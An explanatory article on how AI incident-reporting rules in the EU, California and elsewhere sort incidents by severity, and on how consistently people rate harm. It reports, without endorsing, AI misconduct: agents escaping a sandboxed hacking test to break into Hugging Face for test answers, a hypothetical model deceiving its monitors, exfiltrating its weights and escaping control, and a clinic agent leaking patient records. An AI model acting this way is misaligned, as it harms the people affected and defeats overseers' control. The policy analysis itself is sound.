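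Two values would also help with the clinic's first report. On the day of the leak, the actual harm to patients' health is rated 1, and it stays there until somebody connects the injury with the stolen record. With a second value, the clinic could warn the regulator that fraud was likely and a dangerous error in a patient's treatment was possible.

Estimating potential severity requires another judgement, and a more speculative one. A company also has an obvious reason to conclude that little could have gone wrong. The regulator could reduce this bias by asking the company only for facts, such as what stopped the harm and which safeguards had already failed, and having its own officials estimate the potential severity. They would need to do this only for incidents where the estimate could change what happens next.

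## How the reporting rules sort incidents

A reporting law makes some of these choices before the clinic opens the form, by setting which incidents must be reported and how soon. It can sort incidents into groups that look like severity categories but aren't.

A threshold separates the incidents a company must report from those it doesn't have to. A deadline tier sets how many days the company has to report, which may depend on what happened. Only a severity scale ranks incidents by how bad they were, as the FAA's table does. But thresholds and deadlines can also put each incident in exactly one category, so an official might mistake "reportable" or "due in two days" for a measure of severity.

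The main rules for AI developers in the European Union and California are these:

| Rules | Who must report | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they have signed it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In use |
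| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

### Four kinds of serious incident in the EU

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a machine or a medical device, or because people use it for a sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure.

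The developer of such a system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
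- an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These are kinds of harm, most of them with a minimum degree, and one incident can easily involve several. If an AI system wrecks a power station and kills an engineer, the incident qualifies because of the death, the lost infrastructure and probably the damaged property. The overlap isn't a problem for the threshold, because any one of the four is enough to meet it.

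An incident can also fall under none of the categories. Suppose an AI fault cuts off a city's power for a week, but nobody gets hurt and engineers fully restore the supply. The disruption was serious but not irreversible, so the developer might not have to report it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a fairly low bar for an injury to count as "serious". An injury can qualify if it requires a hospital stay or temporarily impairs part of the body. Property damage qualifies if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

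The Act has no such qualifier for fundamental rights. Read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection by a recruitment system reportable. The Commission proposes a much narrower reading that counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. This filter is sensible, but the words "large scale" aren't in the Act's definition, and a court could disagree with the Commission's reading.

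Each of these tests involves a judgement about severity but has only two outcomes, so a patient who spends one night in hospital and a patient left paralysed both count as having suffered serious harm.

Nobody has to file these reports yet. The obligation was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft guidance and a reporting template. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed it. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Commission was legally required to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but a year later Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft.

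### Deadlines that don't follow severity

The European Commission's *Article 73*, a copy of the reporting rules as amended in July 2026, lists the following time limits. They run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
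| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. In the draft guidance, the Commission limits the two-day deadline to widespread infringements that are also serious incidents.

The time limits for reporting depend mostly on the kind of harm, although the Commission's summary of the article describes them as depending on severity. The destruction of a power substation must be reported within two days, even if nobody is hurt. One death must be reported within ten days, and an accident that paralyses 200 people within 15. Ranking these events by deadline would put the substation first and the 200 injured people last, which is nearly the reverse of how most people would rank them by harm.

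The order makes more sense as a measure of urgency, because a damaged power grid may need an emergency response and an infringement in several countries may still be spreading. The Act also says the 15-day reporting period must take account of severity, so the developer should presumably report the 200 injuries sooner than a single broken leg. But it doesn't define severity levels or attach shorter deadlines to them.

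The reporting deadline can also depend on geography. In the earlier example of fifty clinics with the same faulty agent, suppose the agent is high-risk and the leaks are serious enough to report. If all the clinics are in one country, the developer has 15 days to report. If they are spread over four countries, the same leaks might be a widespread infringement, and the developer would have two days, even though the patients have lost the same amount of privacy.

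### When two deadlines apply

The AI system that wrecked the power station and killed an engineer seems to trigger both the two-day and the ten-day limit. Both limits override the 15-day rule, but neither overrides the other. The Commission lists the limits in its draft guidance without explaining what to do when they overlap.

The earliest deadline probably governs. Each limit sets the last day on which a developer can report, so a report on day two meets both limits, while a report on day nine meets only the ten-day limit. A developer could argue that the ten-day limit is a special rule for deaths and replaces the two-day limit. But that would give the developer eight extra days because somebody had died, which the lawmakers can hardly have intended.

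Let dᵢ be the time limit for condition i. The deadline for a reportable incident x is then

D(x) = min {dᵢ : x meets condition i}.

This works like the highest-category rule, but with the shortest deadline instead of the highest severity. Every reportable incident gets exactly one deadline. But an official who knows only that a report was due in two days can't tell whether anyone died.

An incident can also change tiers after it happens. Suppose an AI system injures a patient, who dies 12 days later. If the ten-day period started when the developer learned of the injury, it ended before the death. Presumably the death starts a new period, but this is not explicit in the text. The Act allows developers to file an incomplete report early and complete it later, which can avoid most of this problem.

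### The clinic under the AI Act

The clinic's agent may not be high-risk, since handling patient records isn't clearly one of the Act's sensitive purposes. If it isn't high-risk, Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report the leak, the fraud or the injury.

If the agent is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the developer to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The leak might qualify if 40,000 patients are enough for a "large scale" infringement. The injury from the wrong dose would not have to be reported under Article 73, because medical devices have their own reporting system. The authority that receives the AI report might therefore learn about the leak but not the injury.

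If the agent is high-risk for some other reason, the injury also counts. The leak led to the injury only indirectly, through the fraud, but the Act covers indirect harm. The Commission's test in the draft guidance is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI incident, and here it would not have. The fraud is harder to classify because the Commission's criteria for property, such as whether the owner can still use it, suit a damaged building better than $300,000 of stolen money.

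The developer would have 15 days to report either the leak or the injury, or 10 days if the patient died. The clinic must also tell the developer first and then the authorities, and the Commission proposes that it do so within 24 hours. The clinic would have to file the developer's report only if it couldn't reach the developer.

The clinic would normally also have to report the leak to a data protection authority within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission acknowledges this overlap in its draft guidance but leaves the details for later.

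The same division applies in other industries. Developers of some high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so under Article 73 they have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this to AI in power, water and road traffic. In one of its examples, a system that decides whose electricity to cut during a shortage systematically chooses low-income areas. The developer would have to report that discrimination under the AI Act. If the cuts also killed somebody, the developer would apparently report the death under the other laws.

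This arrangement saves companies from reporting the same harm twice, but it makes a severity category less reliable. An authority can rate only the harms in the reports it receives. If it rated the severity of the discriminatory power cuts from the AI Act report alone, the rating would leave out the death.

Other industries also divide their reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. It adds that authorities with several systems need a way to pass information between them. For the power cuts, somebody would have to combine the two reports before choosing an overall severity.

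### A separate code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under different rules. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

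The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, has the same reporting deadlines: two days for incidents involving infrastructure, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. It also sets a five-day deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

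A cybersecurity breach is a kind of event rather than a kind of harm, and it isn't one of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so it creates new overlaps between tiers. A cyberattack that permanently disables a hospital's power supply and kills a patient would fall into the two-day, five-day and ten-day tiers at once. As under Article 73, one report by day two would meet all three deadlines.

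Suppose the clinic's agent runs on one of these models. The developer might treat the leak as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days, or as an infringement of fundamental rights and report it within 15. The Code's examples of cybersecurity breaches are stolen weights and cyberattacks, and an agent that leaks its own user's files isn't clearly either. Either period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the clinic discovered the leak.

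Developers who sign the Code agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to file a final report within 60 days after that. They also agree to match the level of detail to the incident's severity. The Code has no severity levels for this purpose, so each company has to decide how much detail to give for a severe incident.

MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has also published a separate template for these models. The Commission is already using its powers to ask about incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The answers might help an official judge how serious the incidents were, but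 the Commission doesn't seem to have asked for a severity grade.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, contains four kinds of critical safety incident:

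- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

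Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

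Some summaries of the law differ from the text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the incidents involving weights as tampering that "causes serious harm", and includes loss of control that leads to major property damage. The statute requires death or bodily injury for both kinds. A company that relied on this summary might report a costly theft of weights that the law doesn't cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) numbers only three kinds of incident, ending with loss of control, so a company that relied on its list could miss a reportable incident.

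The four kinds of critical safety incident can overlap. A model might deceive its developer's monitoring system, copy its own weights without permission, escape control and kill 60 people. That incident would arguably fit all four kinds, but the developer would still have one deadline, 15 days after discovering it. The state's form must include a field for "the reasons" an incident qualifies, so the developer could list all four. The law also requires fields for the date, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but not for severity.

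If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline depends on what might happen next. A developer would have 24 hours to report a deceptive model that has hurt nobody but poses such a risk, and 15 days to report an incident that killed 60 people and is over. Both deadlines are sensible, but they would be misleading as severity ratings.

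New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of the act covered only critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* gives New York's reporting limit as 72 hours. If that is right, a report on the same incident could be due within three days in New York and 15 days in California, although the incident is equally severe in both.

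In the clinic case, SB 53 doesn't require the clinic to report, because only frontier developers have to. The company that trained the underlying model would have to report the incident only if it involved a "loss of control", which the statute doesn't define. If an agent leaking records against its user's wishes counts as a loss of control, the patient's injury makes the incident reportable. Otherwise the incident falls into none of the four categories. Without the injury, even a leak of 40 million records would probably not be reportable.

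### What falls below the threshold

Much harm falls outside these definitions. A cyberattack by a frontier model that destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody probably would not be reportable in California, unless the model had also deceived its developer. A frontier model that escaped control and broke one person's finger would be reportable, because the law refers to "bodily injury" without requiring it to be serious.

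In the stress test described earlier, Gomez and colleagues' framework escalated five of ten AI incidents, including the espionage campaign and the sexualised Grok images. On the facts they describe, none of the five seems to meet the definition in California's law. Most near misses also fall outside it. Most of the records that Kumar and colleagues collected involved no actual harm, so only the law's deception category could apply to them.

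A breach in July 2026 was harder to classify. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities in an isolated computing environment. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach in California, New York or Illinois, which all use the same definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. But the agents may have used every available means to complete the task without trying to hide anything. The test was also designed to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. They think the hardest thing to show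 would be that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases. Under the Code of Practice, the breach seems to belong in the five-day tier for cyberattacks. The same event could therefore have a five-day deadline in the EU and no category in California.

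Arnold and Llerena also object that California's definition is circular in practice. A company may need a full investigation to know whether its model used deception or made a catastrophe more likely, but the report is meant to give the government that kind of information. They would rather require companies to report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard.

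That would bring in more of the incidents a regulator can learn from. It would also make the threshold vaguer, because a company can more easily tell whether somebody died than whether an event would surprise an official. A broader duty also brings more reports, and the Commission read "fundamental rights" narrowly so that authorities wouldn't receive reports that need no action. The same reason applies here.

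A severity scale would make this trade-off easier. Officials can read every report when a high threshold has already screened out most of the less serious incidents, but with a low threshold they need some way to decide what to read first. The case for a severity category on AI reports therefore becomes stronger as the law covers more incidents.

High thresholds also make trends hard to see. Incidents below the threshold form a kind of residual category that the regulator never sees. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the number doubled from two to four, readers would learn little about whether AI incidents were getting worse, because the count would leave out most harm and the reports don't have to include a severity rating.

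Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few serve both learning and accountability. Companies are more willing to share near misses when a report can't lead to a fine, but a law meant to hold them responsible needs to make reporting mandatory and set a clear threshold for it. A severity label could be useful in both kinds of system, but a company has more reason to dispute the label when a penalty might follow.

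### Where severity scales exist

Companies often rate incident severity internally to decide which team should handle an alert. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI industry has no standard classification for this, which makes it hard to compare one company's decisions with another's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has come closer to a common scale. It separates "AI incidents" from "serious AI incidents", using the same four groups of harm for both. The Commission quotes the definitions in its draft guidance:

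| AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|
| Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach |
| Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

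An event that could have caused harm but didn't is an "AI hazard". These terms form a short severity scale, with hazards at the bottom. The levels overlap if read literally, as the Australian definitions of accidents and incidents do, because every serious incident is also an incident. The highest-category rule removes the overlap by placing each event only in the highest category it meets.

The clinic's leak would be at least an incident on the first day, and the patient's injury would make the whole event a serious incident. This gives the event one clear category, but not a very informative one, since one death and fifty deaths are both serious incidents. The definitions also don't specify how serious a breach of privacy must be to match a serious injury.

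The Commission says it wants to align the EU's rules with the OECD's "wherever possible", but the two don't match exactly. Harm to communities appears only in the OECD's definitions. For fundamental rights, the AI Act's wording is closer to the OECD's lower level, because neither requires the infringement to be serious, but the Commission's narrow reading brings the Act closer to the upper level.

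Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, uses the same definition of an AI incident. The framework adds 29 criteria for describing an incident, including its severity and the types of harm involved, so a reporter can record the type of harm separately from its severity.

A single severity value works better in a narrower area. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Its crash form had a field for the highest alleged injury severity, ranging from no injuries to a fatality. If a driverless car killed a pedestrian and bruised its passenger, the company would enter the fatality.

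This is the highest-category rule applied to one kind of harm. Few people would dispute that a death is worse than a bruise, and a crash usually has an obvious beginning and end. The form recorded property damage separately, so nobody had to compare a wrecked car with a broken arm. The severity value did not include the number of victims, so a crash with five deaths had the same highest severity as a crash with one. The clinic could use such a field for its patient's injury, but the field would not cover the other 39,999 patients.

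As Wei and Heim describe, China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content, a threshold based on the kind of content. China's separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, assign each incident one of four grades: general, relatively major, major or particularly major.

An incident reaches one of the upper three grades if it meets any one of several conditions. A leak of personal data is relatively major if it affects at least one million people, major at ten million and particularly major at 100 million. Financial losses have separate thresholds, starting at five million yuan (about $700,000). Less serious incidents are graded general. Companies have to report only incidents in the upper three grades.

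These rules show that a government can put different kinds of harm on one scale and attach legal duties to the resulting grade. The grade and the duties depend heavily on the thresholds the government chooses. The clinic's incident would be graded general under the thresholds for personal data and financial loss, so the clinic would not have to report it. The leak would need to be 25 times as large to reach the next grade.

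## Would two reporters choose the same category?

Once someone has counted the leaked records, reporters have little room to disagree about whether an incident meets China's threshold of one million. But most severity categories depend on words such as "serious" or "substantial", so two people can read the same report and choose different categories.

### Exclusive categories and consistent ratings

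People can disagree about which category applies even when the categories are mutually exclusive. Suppose a regulator defines psychological harm as minor if the distress lasts less than a month and major if it lasts a month or more. Two doctors reading the same patient's file could still disagree about when the distress ended, and so choose different categories.

Reporters can rate incidents consistently even when categories overlap, if they share a rule for choosing between them. A crash with one death, a hull loss and four serious injuries fits two categories in the FAA's table, but analysts who follow the rule of choosing the highest category that fits will all call it Catastrophic.

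Researchers test consistency by giving several people the same cases and measuring how often they choose the same category. They call this inter-rater agreement. A simple percentage can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two officials sort 100 incidents into "severe" and "not severe":

| | Official B: severe | Official B: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Official A: severe | 5 | 5 |
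| Official A: not severe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, which sounds impressive. But each official calls only 10% of the incidents severe. If they had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

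κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. The officials score only 0.44 because when one of them calls an incident severe, the other agrees just half the time. A scheme with a single category would produce 100% agreement, but its kappa would be undefined because the formula becomes 0/0.

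Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing 3,447 cases agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that about 92% agreement would be expected by chance, presumably because each doctor gave the same answer for nearly every case. The doctors and the research team agreed on only 69.0% of the 335 cases used to compare them, but kappa was higher, at 0.37.

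For ordered categories, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. This suits triage better than it suits a legal deadline that depends on whether an incident is rated 3 or 4, because a one-level disagreement about that rating could decide whether a company has broken the law.

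### Agreement about AI harms

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the language model behind MIT's tracker rated about 20% of incidents one or two points away from a human's severity rating. On the five-point scale, two points is the difference between minor and severe. Disagreements were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. A few ratings differed by much more, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

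Mylius had already tried to reduce errors caused partly by commentary in the original articles. The model first lists the harms in an incident, then rates them in a separate step without seeing the articles. A company's own account of an incident could sway an official in a similar way, though probably towards a lower rating.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later, more formal test. Two experts independently read reports of 10 incidents and rated the severity of 10 types of harm in each. The weighted kappa for these 100 ratings was 0.31, which is only fair agreement. The experts had the same reports and instructions and weren't allowed to use outside information, so the disagreement must have come from how they interpreted the evidence or the scale.

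The low figure may exaggerate the problem. Most incidents probably do negligible harm of most types, which makes chance agreement high, as in the prison study. Ten incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. For example, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on incident data and found a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a wide 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

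MIT then compared eight language models with the labels that the two experts settled on after discussing their differences. On harm severity, several models agreed with those labels at least as closely as the experts had agreed with each other (0.31), without any change to the models' instructions. On its *incident view* page, MIT tells users that the tracker's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts.

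That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two experts didn't agree very well. The comparison also favours the models, because a label two experts settled on after discussion probably contains fewer mistakes, and is easier to match, than one expert's first rating. MIT plans to have experts review more incidents, which would give a firmer benchmark.

A model may still be useful for tracking trends, because the same model can rate every report. Even if its ratings are slightly too harsh, they can show whether incidents are getting worse, as long as the harshness doesn't change. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time when researchers repeated the task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Replacing the model partway through would make earlier and later ratings hard to compare, but MIT plans to reclassify the whole database when it switches.

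Errors in individual ratings become more troublesome under the highest-category rule. Suppose an incident did negligible harm of every type, and each rating has an independent 5% chance of being too high. With one harm type, the incident has a 5% chance of ending up in too high a category. With ten harm types, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and with the 13 types MIT now uses it is about 49%. Adding a harm type closes a gap in the scheme, but it also gives raters another opportunity to push an incident up by mistake.

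The rule requires severity levels to match across harm types. Mylius explicitly didn't claim that the tracker's levels do, though the tracker's website lets users sort incidents by their highest severity score.

People can disagree even before they rate severity. Mengesha and colleagues asked raters whether incidents matched a precise question, either about injuries from autonomous vehicles or about chatbots and self-harm. Average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for the chatbot question. The raters also recorded severity, but the published agreement figures cover only the matching.

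High overall agreement can also hide low agreement on a single category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents. Their overall kappa was 0.76, but for conflict-of-interest protections it was 0.17.

Harm seems to be one of the harder things to label. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, had three people describe five AI security incidents using the same fields. Overlap between their answers averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background than the third, so better guidance might have helped.

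### What hospitals have found

Hospitals have more experience of asking staff to rate harm. Williams, Szekendi and colleagues tested two versions of a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015). They sent nine scenarios to safety managers at about 100 healthcare organisations. In three of the scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score with either version.

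In the first version, respondents had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm", which could easily describe the same injury. The second version had simpler levels, but its respondents confused moderate harm with mild or severe harm. Kappa was 0.51 for the first version and 0.47 for the second. Different groups of managers took the two surveys, so the small drop may not mean the second version was less reliable, but the revision doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

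Agreement was much lower in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 287 South Korean nurses. The nurses rated nine scenarios on a seven-level scale, from a near miss to a "sentinel event", which may have contributed to a death. Kappa was 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose sentinel event. Two nurses picked at random would have agreed on that scenario about a third of the time.

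Two nurses chosen at random would have agreed 57% of the time about surgery on the wrong part of the body, where the harm was clearer. The mislabelled specimen is more like an AI privacy leak, because the harm in both cases depends on what happens next. One nurse might imagine a repeated blood test, while another might imagine a patient who gets the wrong treatment and dies.

Small research teams have reached higher agreement. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (Hope, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), two team members reached a kappa of 0.79 when rating severity in reports about injected medicines for dying patients. In *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021), two researchers reached 0.63 when rating the harm described in patients' complaints. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the more experienced raters reached 0.58 on the second version of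 the scale.

These figures come from different cases and different versions of kappa, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a few trained officials working from detailed definitions would rate AI incidents more consistently than hundreds of companies. Training probably won't help equally at every severity level. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine clinicians rated 400 cases after a standard training session and agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm.

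### Deaths filed under other categories

Reporters can put even a death in the wrong category. Manufacturers and hospitals report problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and classify each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". They must choose "death" whenever the device might have played a part in a patient's death or the cause of death is unknown.

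In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) checked whether reporters classified patient deaths as deaths. They used software to search reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient died". It found 290,141 reports of serious injury or death, of which reporters had classified 151,145 as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining reports. In 23% of those, the written description said that the patient had died.

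Across the whole collection, an estimated 31,552 deaths, or 17% of the total, were filed under categories other than death. This matters for triage because death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

Some of these reports may have been in the right category, since a patient with a faulty device can die of something plainly unrelated. The figures also don't show whether reporters chose the other categories because they misunderstood the rule, were careless or wanted to avoid attention.

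The FDA's categories still depend on the reporter's judgement, and reporters can also mistakenly choose a category that is too severe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about devices that use AI. Reporters had classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Those two involved the same blood glucose monitor, and both described the death as unrelated to the device.

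Hope and colleagues found a similar mismatch in England and Wales. They examined 388 incidents that staff had filed as "no harm" between 2017 and 2022. In 107 of them (28%), the written description included some harm. Most of it was mild, but in one case a nurse had given a patient ten times the prescribed dose of an antipsychotic, and the researchers judged that this had hastened the patient's death.

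Not all of the 107 reports were mistakes by staff. Forty-three described psychological harm, which the national definitions at the time didn't explicitly include. The researchers used broader definitions that also covered distress to relatives. A nurse who filed a family's distress as "no harm" could therefore have been following the rules. The study looked only at "no harm" reports, so it couldn't reveal incidents that staff had rated too high.

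England and Wales replaced that reporting system in 2023, so the 28% may not apply to its successor. But the method would suit AI reports. A regulator could search the descriptions for harms that don't match the category and have officials read a sample, but only if the form asks for a description as well as a category.

### What each party can see

In these studies, the researchers could compare a category with a fuller account of the same event. The organisations involved in an AI incident may each have only part of the account. In the clinic case, the developer's logs show an agent releasing 40,000 records. The clinic's medical staff see a patient injured by a wrong dose and may not know that the false record came from the leak. The insurer sees $300,000 of false claims. If each of them filed an honest report at that point, using the levels assumed earlier, the reports would look like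 this:

| Reporter | Privacy | Money | Injury | Highest known level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | 3 |
| Medical staff | Unknown | Unknown | 3 | 3 |
| Insurer | Unknown | 2 | Unknown | 2 |

The insurer chooses a lower category than the other two, although nobody has made a mistake. The developer and the medical staff choose the same category, but each is reporting a harm the other doesn't know about. A study of inter-rater agreement would still count their matching choices as a success.

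A regulator who recognised that the reports concerned one incident could take the highest known level for each harm type and recover the full profile, (3,2,3). But it may be hard to tell that they do. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority give each initial report a number that the reporter can quote in later reports. This would link the developer's first and second reports, but the insurer would have no reason to know the developer's number.

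More technical data wouldn't fill every gap in an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information needed to explain an agent's failure, including activity logs, the agent's written reasoning and details of the tools it used. This information, which public incident databases usually lack, could show why the clinic's agent released the records, but not what happened to the patient. Bieringer and colleagues note that some reporters may struggle to work out the harm, and suggest leaving this to a committee or a company's risk managers.

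Automatic monitoring has limits too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were failures in the services themselves, and a monitor at an AI company would be even less likely to detect an injury at a clinic.

Van Dael and colleagues matched five years of patients' complaints at a large London hospital with reports by its staff, and found 446 events that both had described. Patients described greater harm than staff in 59.6% of them. Patients said 78 events caused major harm or death, but staff had filed 69.2% of those 78 as near misses, no harm or low harm.

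Patients who complain aren't typical, and these events made up only 0.6% of the staff reports. The comparison can't show who was right either. Staff usually report soon after an event, while patients write later, when they know more about the consequences. A patient's family may also blame the hospital for a death that the illness would have caused anyway. But patients gave the same rating to every event that staff rated as major harm or death, so the two groups disagreed about the worst harms only when the patient's rating was higher.

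### First reports and final reports

Earlier sections gave the clinic's incident the profile (3,1,1) for the day of the leak, because nobody yet knew of any fraud or injury. A 1 for injury should mean somebody checked and found negligible harm. The clinic hadn't checked, so (3, unknown, unknown) would be more accurate.

An unknown level doesn't prevent the regulator from using the highest-category rule. If K is the set of harm types with known levels, then

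S(x) ≥ max {sᵢ(x) : i in K}.

The clinic's first report would therefore give the severity as "at least 3". That remains true as the fraud and the injury are discovered. If the patient later dies, the profile becomes (3,2,4) and the incident's severity rises to 4, which is consistent with "at least 3" but would have made a plain 3 wrong.

"At least 3" is not quite a single category, so the regulator may want a final report with every unknown filled in, but some unknowns will remain. The clinic may never learn whether anyone read most of the leaked records, and a rule that forced it to choose a level would only encourage guessing. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between known, estimated and unknown values, so the clinic can give its best guess and label it as an estimate.

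A company could also misuse "unknown" to avoid an embarrassing answer. The regulator could ask what the company had done to find out and when it expected to know. "Unknown" would be a reasonable answer about the patients' injuries in the first week, but much less so about the number of leaked records, which the company should be able to count.

Revisions can also distort trends. Suppose 100 incidents occur every year. Ten are rated severe when first reported, and ten more are re-rated severe exactly a year later, when their full harm comes to light. At the end of 2029, the regulator's records would show 20 severe incidents for 2028 but only ten for 2029. Severe incidents would appear to have halved, although both years had the same number.

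The regulator can avoid this by comparing incidents at the same age, for example at the severity recorded 12 months after each first report. It should also keep the first rating on record, because comparing it with the later one would show which kinds of harm companies tend to underestimate.

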